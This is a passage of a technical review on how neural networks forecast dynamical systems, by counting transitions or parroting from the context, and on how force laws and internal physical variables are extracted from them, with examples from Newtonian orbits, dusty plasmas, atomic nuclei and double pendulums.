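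In the experiments, the error in the networks' long-run distribution fell at roughly this rate. Counting would produce this rate, but so would many other ways of averaging over a sample. Bao, Lai and Gilpin also cite earlier work showing that a two-layer transformer can count transitions in its context. That work makes their explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that the networks in these experiments learned to count.

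The networks made larger errors on new systems whose transition statistics differed more from those of the training system, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Pure counting doesn't explain this, because a network that only counted transitions in the context would give the same forecast whatever system it had trained on. The networks may instead start with expectations from training, which the context gradually outweighs. Statisticians represent such expectations by adding imaginary counts to the real ones. With one imaginary count in every cell of the three-bin table, the forecast after M changes from ½, 0 and ½ to 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7.

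As training continued, the error on new runs of the training system fell, rose as the network began to overfit, and then fell again much later, a pattern called double descent. The error on unfamiliar systems also went through a double descent, but earlier. Bao, Lai and Gilpin take this to mean that the networks learn information during training that is useful for other systems, but that details specific to the training system limit its usefulness. If so, the best time to stop training depends on which systems the network will have to forecast.

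### Reconstructing what the network can't see

Nonlinear experiments by Duthé and colleagues provide more direct evidence of delay embedding. The transformers had one layer and one head, as in their spring experiments, but also included a feed-forward layer. The researchers trained and tested each network on the same system or family of systems, so these experiments concern hidden variables, not transfer to new equations.

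The first system was the Van der Pol oscillator, which has a kind of friction that adds energy to small swings and removes it from large ones, so the motion settles into a steady cycle. A feed-forward network given only the current state did about as well as a transformer given five states when the inputs included both position and velocity, but the transformer did far better when they included only position. The oscillator passes through most positions twice in each cycle, once in each direction, so a single position isn't enough to determine which way it is moving. The transformer's attention added a different number to the hidden state for each direction, which allowed the feed-forward layer to distinguish them.

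The feed-forward network received only one reading, so the comparison shows the value of past readings more than the value of attention. A polynomial fitted to past readings did about as well as the transformers that weren't given the order of their inputs, but not as well as those that were. *Time-Delayed Transformers for Data-Driven Modeling of Low-Dimensional Dynamics* (Alcalde, Widhalm and Yılmaz, 2026) presents a one-layer transformer designed as a nonlinear version of an older method, which predicts the next state as a weighted sum of several past states. The transformer matched the older method on nearly linear systems and did much better on chaotic ones.

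A network can fail to reconstruct the full state even when it has enough readings. Duthé and colleagues also simulated a reaction–diffusion equation, which describes a substance that spreads and reacts, and gave the networks five readings from a single point. The long-term motion has only two dimensions, but networks with two numbers in their hidden state squeezed that motion nearly into a curve, and some predicted worse than a network with no history. With three numbers, the hidden state formed a clear two-dimensional surface.

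In a third experiment, the networks received the velocity at one point in a fluid flowing past a cylinder. They predicted the next reading well without the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity and affects how vortices form behind the cylinder. But their hidden states for different Reynolds numbers overlapped. When Duthé and colleagues used the hidden states to reconstruct the whole flow, the error was nearly 70 times larger than for a network that had received the Reynolds number. A network can therefore make good short-term forecasts without fully identifying the system's state.

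### Copying from the context

A network could also forecast an unfamiliar system by nearest match, as with the library of falls, but using the context as its library. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, turned this into a short algorithm:

1. Take the last D readings.
2. Find the D consecutive readings earlier in the context that are closest to them.
3. Copy the readings that followed, up to the end of the context, and repeat them if the forecast needs to be longer.

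Parroting uses delay embedding too, because the D readings stand in for the full state.

The three-bin series shows how parroting differs from a transfer operator. The latest pair, L M, appears twice earlier in the context, followed once by H M and once by H H. A table of pairs uses both cases and predicts H, then M or H with equal probability. Parroting copies one continuation and ignores the other. Simplex projection, a forecasting method from 1990, lies between the two because it averages over several of the closest matches. All three are familiar statistical methods.

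Zhang and Gilpin tested parroting on 135 chaotic systems against several large forecasting networks that other researchers had trained on huge collections of time series. Each method was given 512 readings of one variable and had to predict the next 300, or ten Lyapunov times. Parroting had the lowest average error and reproduced the attractors best. It needed about a millionth of the computation of Chronos, the most accurate transformer in the comparison. On data from real electronic circuits, its average error over 50 steps was 0.083, compared with 0.111 for Chronos. Two other networks did slightly better than parroting on a turbulent flow.

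Longer contexts help parroting because they contain closer matches. On an attractor of dimension d, the distance to the closest match falls as C^(−1/d), where C is the context length, and so does the one-step forecast error. Halving the error takes four times as much context in two dimensions and eight times as much in three. Zhang and Gilpin found that the measured rates followed this pattern across systems.

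A parroted forecast eventually repeats itself, which a chaotic system never does, but it can still be hard to distinguish from a forecast based on a transfer operator. Bao, Lai and Gilpin say that their networks go beyond parroting, but their evidence doesn't fully rule it out. A long copied stretch contains transitions in roughly the right proportions, so it would give similar eigenvalues. The error in its long-run distribution should also fall at about 1/C, because a longer context allows longer copies. The growing effective memory is evidence against copying with a fixed D, but Zhang and Gilpin point out that attention could in principle choose a different D for each series.

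Changing the context could help distinguish the two methods. In the three-bin series, changing the fourth reading from M to H makes both continuations of L M begin with H H. The table of pairs would then predict H H with probability 1 instead of ½. A network that copied from the second match would give the same forecast as before.

### Does this explain Chronos and Panda?

Chronos is a natural test of whether the account applies to larger networks, because Bao, Lai and Gilpin borrowed its way of dividing readings into bins. The evidence of copying is stronger in Chronos than in the small transformers. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) shows that Chronos's attention concentrates on the places in earlier cycles that correspond to the next reading. In one test, Chronos copied a rising stretch from early in the context even though the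 series was about to fall. It could not make this mistake when the context had no rising stretch at the start.

Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, removed attention heads from Chronos. Some of its heads are sharp, meaning that they put nearly all their weight on a few earlier readings, while others spread it widely. Removing 32 per cent of the heads, starting with the most spread out, left the copying intact, but removing just one sharp head could stop it. At least some of the sharp heads therefore contribute to the copying.

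They also describe attention as a form of kernel regression, a statistical method that averages past outcomes and gives more weight to those from similar situations. If the weights fall off steeply as similarity decreases, the forecast nearly copies the outcome of the closest match. If they fall off slowly, many matches contribute, as they do in a transition table. The small transformers and Chronos may therefore use versions of the same method, although nobody seems to have tested this by changing how steeply the attention weights fall off.

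Chronos does more than copy. With short contexts it forecasts better than parroting does, and Zhang and Gilpin suggest that it continues the local trend when there are few good matches. Other large forecasters seem to copy less. Chronos-Bolt, a later version of Chronos, spreads its attention more evenly over the context. Several networks trained to minimize squared error drift towards the average in long forecasts. Once the details have become unpredictable, the average gives the lowest expected squared error.

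Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) designed Panda, a transformer with 21 million parameters, specifically for chaotic systems. They trained it on about 20,000 artificial systems, made by altering and combining 129 known ones. It forecast 9,300 unseen systems more accurately than Chronos and the other networks they tested. It could also forecast some fluid flows, although it was trained only on systems with a few variables. They chose a design that predicts a fixed stretch of time all at once, partly to avoid parroting.

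Panda's method is less clear. Lai and colleagues found that its attention mostly links different parts of the context, whereas a numerical method using only the last few states would mainly link each part to its neighbours. Some of the attention patterns resemble recurrence maps, which mark the times when a system returns close to an earlier state. Both transition counting and parroting depend on such returns. But these findings come from observing the attention, not intervening on it, and a recurrence map doesn't show what the network does with the matches. Panda also receives all of a system's variables together, so it may need delay embedding less than the small transformers do.

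Both counting and copying depend on the future resembling the context. If the context ends before a system collapses, it contains no transitions into collapse to count and no collapse to copy. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested Panda on a simulated food chain that can collapse. Panda predicted several cycles accurately, but in longer forecasts it could drift towards a constant value, and it did not reliably detect the collapse. This is consistent with a method based on the context's statistics, though a drift towards the average would cause the same failure.

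A network could in principle do better by estimating the new system's equations from the context. In *Test-Time Forecasting*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) built networks that work somewhat like this. They proved that one attention layer without softmax, applied repeatedly, can use gradient descent to fit a regression that predicts each state from the one before. This regression is much like the one that could explain the spring networks. Adding nonlinear functions of the state extends the method to chaotic systems. In one experiment, a network with 17 parameters forecast how a substance would drift with a current and slowly spread out. The researchers could read the ratio of these two effects from the weights the network fitted to the context, even for ratios outside the training range.

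The researchers designed these networks to fit a model of the dynamics, so the results show that the method is possible but not that Panda or Chronos uses it. In October 2026, they still called it an open question whether large forecasters learn general strategies for predicting from context.

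## Extracting a force law as a formula

A transformer trained on orbits can represent a force across many numbers and several layers, so researchers have to search for it after training. They can avoid much of that search by designing a network in which one small part computes only one thing, such as the effect of one body on another, and then fitting a formula to that part. This approach has recovered known force laws from simulations, and Newton's law of gravitation from the motions of bodies in the solar system. However, people must supply much of the physics in advance, and the formula sometimes describes the physical system better than it describes the network.

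### Bodies that send messages

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained graph networks on simulations of four or eight particles. A graph network predicts each particle's acceleration in three steps:

1. A small network called the message function takes the properties of two particles, such as their positions, masses and charges, and outputs a list of numbers, the message.
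2. The graph network adds up all the messages sent to a particle.
3. A second small network, the node function, takes this total and the receiving particle's own properties and outputs the acceleration.

Newtonian mechanics has the same structure. The forces on a body add up to a net force, and dividing that by the body's mass gives its acceleration. But a message doesn't have to be a force. If it contains 100 numbers, the message function can encode a pair of particles in many other ways that the node function can still use.

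Cranmer and colleagues therefore tried three ways of limiting the messages. The bottleneck method gave each message only as many components as the simulation had dimensions. The L1 method kept 100 components but penalized large values, which pushed most components towards zero. The KL method added random noise to the messages and penalized components that still carried information.

To test whether the messages were forces, the researchers fitted the message components that varied most as weighted sums of the true force's components, for four force laws in both two and three dimensions. With the bottleneck, R² was at least 0.947 in all eight cases. Without any limit on the messages, it was never above 0.036, although those networks predicted accelerations about as accurately. With the L1 penalty, R² was at least 0.977 in six cases but almost zero in the two with charged particles, where predictions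 were still about as accurate as with the other methods. The limits therefore had a large effect on whether people could read the force from the messages, and prediction accuracy did not show when a limit had failed.

### Why a message is a transformed force

*Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) argued that small messages must carry forces. Here fₖ is the force on a particle from its neighbour k, eₖ is the message from that neighbour, and φ is the node function. We ignore mass for now and suppose that the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours.

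With one neighbour, φ(e₁) = f₁. With two, φ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂. Together these give

φ(e₁ + e₂) = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂)

A continuous function with this property is linear, so φ multiplies the message by a matrix. If messages and forces have the same number of components, the matrix is square, and it has an inverse because it must be able to produce every possible force. Each message is then the inverse matrix times the force.

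Training doesn't determine which matrix the network uses. Suppose two neighbours exert the forces (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the net force is (1, 2). A message function that rotates every force by 90 degrees sends (0, 1) and (−2, 0), which add to (−2, 1). The node function rotates this back and gets (1, 2). Any other rotation would work equally well, and so would stretching the forces.

A formula for one message component therefore describes the force along some arbitrary direction. For particles joined by springs, Cranmer and colleagues obtained

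1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

where Δx and Δy are the differences in position and r is the distance. This is almost exactly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), the force of a spring with a natural length of 1, measured along a tilted axis. The small constant is harmless. If every training example has the same number of particles, the network can add a constant to each message and subtract the total later.

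The matrix can also depend on the receiving particle, because the node function receives that particle's properties. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) saw the effect of this when they repeated the experiment in *SymTorch*, a software package for extracting formulas from networks. For forces proportional to both masses, the formulas left out the receiver's mass, because the message function had computed the acceleration that one particle causes in another instead of the force between them. Using either one gives the same predictions.

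### Trading accuracy against length

Symbolic regression is used to fit a formula to the message function. PySR, the program that Tan and colleagues used, alters and recombines formulas in separate populations. It compares a few formulas at a time, scoring them higher for accuracy and lower for length, and makes an altered copy of the one with the best score. It periodically simplifies the formulas, adjusts their constants and moves some between populations.

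A formula's length is the number of variables, constants and operations in it, with complicated operations such as logarithms counting for more. The program keeps the most accurate formula it finds at each length. The table shows part of Cranmer and colleagues' list of these formulas for one message component in a two-dimensional simulation where the force is proportional to 1/r. The sender's mass is m₂.

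| Length | Formula | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −34.8Δx/r² | 31.17 | 0.39 |
| 10 | −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | (Δy − 15.6m₂Δx)/r² | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 18 | (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

Each formula's score is the fall in the logarithm of the error since the previous formula, divided by the increase in length. The score is highest at length 16, where the formula first has the right form in both directions. Beyond that length, extra terms hardly reduce the error. Dividing by r² is correct for a 1/r force because Δx and Δy grow with distance.

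The choice between formulas is not always so clear. For a 1/r² force, the scores calculated from the published errors are 0.44 for a formula of length 12 that contains only Δy and 0.42 for one of length 20 that contains both directions, although the longer formula's error is almost nine times smaller. Both have the right dependence on distance, but a researcher who didn't know the answer would have to decide how much accuracy must improve to justify an extra term.

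The graph network makes the search feasible by splitting it up. If the message function and the node function each require a search through a billion formulas, searching for them separately covers two billion, while searching for the combined formula directly would cover a billion times a billion. When Cranmer and colleagues ran a search on raw data from six particles, they got a meaningless formula that fitted badly. Transformers may eventually speed up the search. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) proposes using them to find formulas for the networks that control simulated creatures.

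The next table shows how often the search recovered the correct form of the force.

| Limit on messages | Cranmer and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Bottleneck | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| L1 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| KL | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Pruning | not tried | 8 of 8 |

The two columns count different things. Cranmer and colleagues tested four forces in two and three dimensions. Tan and colleagues tested two message components for each of four forces, and accepted some formulas that contained only one direction. Pruning removes the least variable message components during training. Tan and colleagues present it as a method that doesn't require knowing the number of dimensions beforehand. But they pruned until the number of message components matched the number of dimensions in the system, so it is unclear how they would have known when to stop in an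 unfamiliar system.

### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained on 30 years of positions and velocities from NASA's HORIZONS system, sampled every half hour starting in 1980, and validated on the next three years. NASA computes these data by fitting a model of gravity to observations, so they already follow a law very close to Newton's.

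Lemos and colleagues built a good deal of physics into the network:

- A message depends only on the displacement between two bodies and on one adjustable number for each body, so the position of the whole system in space makes no difference.
- The message from one body to another is exactly the opposite of the message in return, as Newton's third law requires.
- The network divides a body's total message by the body's adjustable number to get its acceleration. This is Newton's second law, and it makes the number act as a mass. The Sun's number is fixed at 1.
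- The training program rotated the whole system at random in every round, to discourage the network from treating any direction as special.

They also gave the network distances as logarithms and directions as angles, because distances and forces in the solar system vary enormously.

The trained network predicted accelerations with an error of about 0.2 per cent, but its orbits drifted away from the true ones after several months. Lemos and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on 500 examples of the message function's output, allowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Of more than 100 million formulas tested, the one with the best score was

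F = −G M₁M₂ **r**/r³

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies, r is its length, M₁ and M₂ are the learned masses and G is a learned constant. Since **r**/r³ has size 1/r², this is Newton's law of gravitation.

The masses had an average error of 9.1 per cent. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the message function with the formula and fitted the masses again, which reduced the error to 1.6 per cent. With the new masses, the formula predicted the three validation years as accurately as Newton's law did with the correct masses.

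The largest errors in mass were for bodies with little influence on others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so it can be inferred only from the motion of other bodies. More training would not solve this, because the data contain very little information about these masses.

Lemos and colleagues say that they could recover the law only because of the assumptions they built in. They assumed that bodies act on each other in pairs, that these effects add up, and that each body has one relevant number, which converts force into acceleration. How the force depends on distance and on the two masses, and the values of the masses themselves, had to come from the data.

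Even part of the force law follows from the assumptions. If the data show that a body's acceleration doesn't depend on its own mass, the force on it must be proportional to that mass. By the third law, the force must then also be proportional to the other body's mass. The remaining part is the inverse square of the distance, which Newton could derive for circular orbits in a few lines from Kepler's third law. Still, the network had to find this dependence without starting from a formula, while also estimating the unknown masses. A transformer without these assumptions, fine-tuned to predict forces, produced only nonsensical laws.

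Researchers can also supply almost all of the physics themselves. Tan and colleagues trained a network on just ten measurements of a damped spring and penalized it for violating the spring's equation of motion. They then used symbolic regression to recover the analytical solution. This is a useful way to solve a known equation, but it provides little evidence about what a network would learn from the measurements alone.

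### Forces between dust particles

The method is more useful when nobody already knows the force law. A dusty plasma is a gas of electrons, ions and charged specks of dust, as in Saturn's rings. *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2023) studied one in the laboratory. The journal PNAS published the work in 2025 as *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*.

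Researchers suspended 9 to 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, in an argon plasma and tracked them in three dimensions. Three small networks, trained together, computed separate contributions to each particle's horizontal acceleration: the force from every other particle, the force from the surroundings, and the drag of the gas. The networks could infer the particles' different sizes because heavier particles float lower. According to Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025), the team needed more than a year of weekly discussions to find the right structure for the networks.

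Unlike Lemos and colleagues, Yu and colleagues did not require the forces between two particles to be equal and opposite. Ions flowing past a dust particle leave a wake beneath it, so two particles at different heights can push each other unequally, with the plasma accounting for the difference. In one pair of nearly identical particles, one force was about twice the other at the shortest distance. A network with Newton's third law built in could not have represented this. Lisin, Petrov and colleagues (2020) note in *Experimental study of the nonreciprocal effective interactions between microparticles* that theories of the effect date from 1995 and 1996.

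The networks explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in acceleration on test data from all five experiments. But this figure applies to the sum of the three contributions, so errors in one could cancel errors in another. Yu and colleagues checked for this by estimating each particle's mass twice, once from its drag and once from its interactions with other particles. The two estimates agreed closely.

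The new findings concern the particles' charge and the screening length, the distance over which the plasma shields that charge. In standard theory, charge is proportional to a particle's diameter, and so to its mass raised to the power 1/3. Yu and colleagues instead found exponents from 0.30 to 0.80, rising with gas pressure. They have no explanation for this, since collisions in the gas should lower the exponent. Eight times the mass should double the charge, but an exponent of 0.80 multiplies it by about 5.3. The screening length also grew with particle size and varied by almost a factor of three, although theorists usually treat it as a property of the plasma alone. An earlier experiment on vibrating dust found a similar trend.

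Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026) describes this as one of the few cases in which AI has discovered new physical laws. That is somewhat generous, because the researchers did not extract a new formula. They fitted a known one to the networks' output for particles at the same height:

F = (A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ)e^(−ρ/λ)

Here ρ is the horizontal distance, λ is the screening length and A depends on the charges. Yu and colleagues point out that the curve visibly deviates from the networks' forces in places, and warn that the wakes may cause some of the apparent dependence of λ on size.

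The result for charge is stronger. When Yu and colleagues simulated particles that followed the standard rule, their method recovered that rule, so the departures from it in the experiment are probably real. *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma* (2026) uses simulated data to look for a short formula for the interaction itself.

### Matching the network and matching nature

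An extracted formula can describe the physical system accurately without accurately describing the network it came from. Lemos and colleagues, for example, extracted Newton's law from a network. The law kept the planets in their correct orbits, while the orbits predicted by the network drifted. A formula that described the network faithfully would have produced drifting orbits too.

Cranmer and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of this difference, from a simulation of dark matter. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is. They trained a graph network with the L1 penalty on 215,854 halos. Only one of the 100 message components turned out to carry information, and symbolic regression gave

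δ = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃M), with e = the sum over neighbours of (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆r)^C₇)

where δ is the excess density, M is the halo's mass, Mⱼ is a neighbour's mass, r is the distance to that neighbour and the C's are constants. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

In effect, the new formula adds up the mass within a certain radius. The fitted value of C₇ is about 20, so once a neighbour is fairly distant, doubling its distance divides its contribution by about a million. The hand-designed formula also adds up the mass within a radius, but it uses one chosen in advance and treats the halo's own mass differently.

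Cranmer and colleagues then repeated the whole procedure without the densest 20 per cent of halos and obtained a formula of the same form. The table gives the average errors.

| | Halos used in training | Denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was much more accurate than the network it came from on the denser halos. It generalizes well as a description of the simulation but fails as a description of the network, because no one could have used it to predict that the network's error would more than double. This is partly because Cranmer and colleagues refitted the constants to the simulation data instead of the network's output, which made the formula a better model of dark matter but weakened its connection to the network.

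Tan and colleagues found something similar with the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system of three variables. They mixed the variables into ten measurements and trained a network to compress these back into three numbers and compute their rates of change. Formulas fitted to the central part of the network had almost twice the network's error on the training trajectory, but a much lower error than the network on 200 others.

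A short formula can't reproduce the small irregularities that a network picks up from its training data, and outside the range of that data it continues along a simple curve. This helps if the true law is simple and the search allows the right operations. Tan and colleagues allowed only addition, subtraction and multiplication, which are the operations in the Lorenz equations. If the true law were complicated, preferring short formulas would leave out real effects.

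Researchers should test whether a formula describes a network by comparing it with the network's outputs, including on unfamiliar inputs, before refitting any constants. Testing whether the formula describes nature requires new measurements, and good results on one test can't replace the other.

### Formulas for parts of a transformer

Graph networks are easy to convert into formulas because their designers separate the parts in advance. Tan and colleagues also tried language models, which have no such separation. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, arithmetic problems and fitted formulas to its answers. For the product of two three-digit numbers, x₀ and x₁, the highest-scoring formula was

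x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

Tan and colleagues interpret the extra term as a systematic error in the model's arithmetic. This seems doubtful, because the sine of a whole number jumps around as the number increases, so the term could be fitting scattered mistakes. The search also listed the correct formula for multiplication, as it did for addition and temperature conversion, but that formula did not get the best score. Testing the extra term on new numbers would show whether it predicts the model's mistakes. Even if it does, the term would describe the model's answers, not the steps that lead to them.

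In another experiment, they replaced whole feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with formulas. They first compressed each layer's input to 32 numbers and its output to 8, then fitted one formula for each output. Replacing one layer made the model 2.4 per cent faster and raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 0.444. Replacing four made it 9.8 per cent faster and raised perplexity by up to 3 points.

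Compression caused most of the damage, so the formulas seem to substitute adequately for the compressed layers. But Tan and colleagues chose the layers whose replacement did the least harm, and the 32 inputs are mixtures of many quantities with no known meaning. A formula in such variables can save computing time without helping anyone understand the model.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a network without a suitable design may divide one function among several parts, so that a formula for any single part describes only a fragment of the function. Their package can instead fit a formula that describes the model's behaviour only near one chosen input. In tests on eight datasets, these local formulas matched the networks' outputs much better than the straight-line approximations that researchers commonly use.

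## Internal variables with and without a known meaning

The graph network that led to Newton's law of gravitation received the positions of the planets as inputs, so people had already chosen its main variables. A network that receives only video, or angles measured from a moving Earth, has to compute its own. Researchers have sometimes recognised these variables. One network stored the angles of the Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, and another contained patterns much like the terms of a standard formula for atomic nuclei. A third network needed about the right number of variables to predict a double pendulum, but its designers could not identify two of them.

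A network can predict just as accurately with unfamiliar variables as with familiar ones. Whether people recognise its variables depends mostly on the other constraints imposed by its design and training data.

### Mars as seen from the Sun

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) introduced SciNet, a network with a narrow middle layer, or bottleneck. An encoder compresses observations of a system into a few numbers. A decoder receives those numbers, sometimes with a question such as a time, and outputs an answer. Any information the decoder uses about the system must therefore pass through the bottleneck, whereas a probe can detect energy in a network that doesn't use it.

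In the best-known test, the observations were the directions of Mars and the Sun as seen from the Earth. The network had to predict both angles up to 50 weeks ahead. The bottleneck held two numbers, and the network could only move forward a week by adding a learned constant to each.

Seen from the Sun, on the circular orbits that Iten and colleagues simulated, Mars moves forward by about 3.7 degrees every week and the Earth by about 6.9. The angle of Mars measured from the Earth changes less regularly. Mars appears to move forward by about 5 degrees a week when it is on the far side of the Sun, and backward by about 2.5 degrees a week when the Earth overtakes it.

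After training on 3,665 simulated weekly observations, the network predicted the angles with an error below 0.4 per cent of a full circle. Iten and colleagues plotted the two stored numbers against the angles of the Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, and found that each number was a weighted sum of those angles. They could interpret the numbers because there were only two, the update rule had excluded complicated variables, and they knew which angles to compare them with. The rule could not fully separate the two planets' angles, because a weighted sum of two steadily growing angles also grows steadily.

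*Physics Insights from Neural Networks* (Krenn, 2020) describes this as a switch from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred worldview. Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis had already objected to such descriptions in *Are Neural Networks About to Reinvent Physics?* (Nautilus, 2019), arguing that the network only extracted two numbers and that people supplied the interpretation.

The geometry supports them. The direction of Mars from the Earth depends on the sum of two arrows, one from the Earth to the Sun and one from the Sun to Mars. Ancient Earth-centred models also added two arrows, one to a point moving round a large circle and one from that point to Mars, which moved round a smaller circle. With circular orbits, these can be the same two arrows in the opposite order. Both models then use the same two angles, so the stored numbers don't depend on which body is at the centre. The input also nearly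 contained one of these angles, because the Sun's direction from the Earth is opposite to the Earth's direction from the Sun.

Marcus and Davis also point out that the simulated planets moved in a single plane, although Mars's real orbit is tilted by 1.8 degrees. The real orbit is also elliptical. Mars's angle from the Sun changes about 45 per cent faster at the closest point than at the farthest, so a variable that grows by the same amount every week could not be that angle.

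For a damped pendulum, Iten and colleagues gave the network 50 positions and three bottleneck numbers, and used a different constraint, a penalty on dependence among the numbers. One number came to track friction, another stiffness (the strength of the restoring force), and the third stayed nearly constant. This worked partly because the simulation varied stiffness and friction independently. If stiffer pendulums had also had more friction, the penalty would have favoured a different pair of variables. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on such uncorrelated data.

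### A helix of atomic nuclei

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks to predict up to ten properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from the number of protons, Z, and neutrons, N. The most important property was the binding energy, which is the energy needed to break a nucleus into separate protons and neutrons. Physicists have had an approximate formula for it since 1935:

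E = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃(Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + δ

Here A is N + Z, and experiments determine the constants. The first term grows with the volume of the nucleus. The next three subtract energy to account for surface particles having fewer neighbours, the electric repulsion between protons, and any imbalance between the numbers of protons and neutrons. The pairing term, δ, adds energy when N and Z are both even and subtracts it when both are odd.

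The networks had a separate embedding for each possible value of Z and N, like the bins in the orbit data, so nothing in the input showed that 51 comes after 50. After training, Kitouni and colleagues plotted the embeddings along the three directions in which they varied most. The values of N and Z lay roughly in order along a helix.

To find out what the helix did, the researchers fitted a mathematical helix to the clearest stretch, changed its shape and passed the altered embeddings through the rest of the network. Lengthening the helix raised the predicted energy per particle by a roughly constant amount, as a larger volume term would. For a fixed N, the predicted energy per particle rises and falls in an arc as Z increases. Widening the helix made these arcs sharper, as a larger imbalance term would. These changes in the predictions show that the network uses the helix. The effects were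 cleanest in a network trained on energies calculated from the formula rather than measured energies.

Kitouni and colleagues also examined the last hidden layer. The network's output is a weighted sum of this layer's values. They compared the layer's main directions of variation with terms from nuclear theory, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns are proportional. The largest direction resembled the volume term. A smaller one alternated between even and odd values, like the pairing term. A third had a staircase pattern. The 1935 formula has no such pattern, but a later theory, the nuclear shell model, explains it. In that model, protons and neutrons fill shells, and nuclei with full shells, which occur at "magic numbers" such as 28, 50 and 82, are especially stable.

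The match with the volume term is weak evidence because many growing quantities look alike by this measure. For values of A spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the volume and surface terms have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The alternating and staircase patterns are more distinctive, so a match with either is less likely to come from a general upward trend.

The helix depends partly on the training method. Kitouni and colleagues usually penalized large weights, a standard technique called weight decay. Without it, a network with somewhat comparable accuracy arranged the neutron numbers along a continuous curve that was not a helix. They suggest that coiling the numbers around zero keeps the embeddings small while leaving enough distance between neighbours. The physics seems to lead to a continuous order, which weight decay tends to coil into a helix.

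Kitouni and colleagues conclude that they arrived at a full description of the network's algorithm, but they write in their appendix that the full picture is not completely clear yet. The more cautious statement fits the evidence better. Using symbolic regression on the last hidden layer, they obtained a formula for the binding energy with a typical error of 4,600 kiloelectronvolts, compared with 8,000 for the 1935 formula on the same data. But the new formula contains the term sin(0.25 − 0.13N + 0.2Z), and they describe the formula as less interpretable than the old one.

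### Four variables for a double pendulum

A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Four variables describe its state: the angles of the two arms and the rates at which those angles change. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, tried to find the number of variables, and then the variables themselves, from video alone. Their method has three steps:

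1. Train a network to predict the next frames of a video through a hidden state with many more numbers than the system needs.
2. Estimate in how many independent directions those hidden states vary.
3. Train a second encoder and decoder to squeeze the hidden states into that many numbers, which become the new variables.

The second step uses the Levina–Bickel method, which relies on how quickly neighbours accumulate around a point. On a line, doubling the search distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a surface it multiplies the number by four, and in d dimensions by 2^d. If Tⱼ is the distance from a point to its jth nearest neighbour, the estimate of d is

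1/d ≈ the average of ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) for j = 1 to k − 1

where k is the number of neighbours considered. The program then averages over many points.

For the double pendulum, the estimate was 4.7, meaning that doubling the distance multiplied the number of neighbours by about 26. Four variables should give 16. Chen, Huang and colleagues rounded their estimates to even numbers, which makes sense for mechanical systems because each position comes with a velocity. This gives the correct answer of four, whereas rounding to the nearest whole number would have given five. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) used a different estimate, based on how much information one quantity carries about another. It came closer on the same collection of videos, giving about 2 for a single pendulum and about 4 for the double one.

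The second network predicted the double pendulum well from its four variables, but working out what those variables meant was much harder. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), two loosely matched the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with angular and linear velocities, kinetic and potential energy, and various combinations, and found no good match. "We don't yet understand the mathematical language it is speaking," said Boyuan Chen, who led the work. Kramer (2022) adds in *Learning state variables for physical systems* that the variables have no units and that an expert still has to give them a meaning.

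The team also tried the program on systems for which nobody knew the number of variables. It gave 8 variables for an inflatable figure dancing in a stream of air, 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire. When they restarted the program, the number of variables for each system stayed the same, but the variables changed.

### Why prediction can't select the variables

The changing variables have a simple explanation. Let s be a system's state in the variables a physicist would choose, and let F be the rule that gives the next state. Take any smooth, invertible function h and define new variables z = h(s). To predict the next state in the new variables, a network can convert back to s, apply F and convert again:

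z_next = h(F(h⁻¹(z)))

The decoder can convert z back to s before it draws the next frame, so every prediction stays the same. Accuracy alone therefore gives no reason to prefer s to z, however much video is used.

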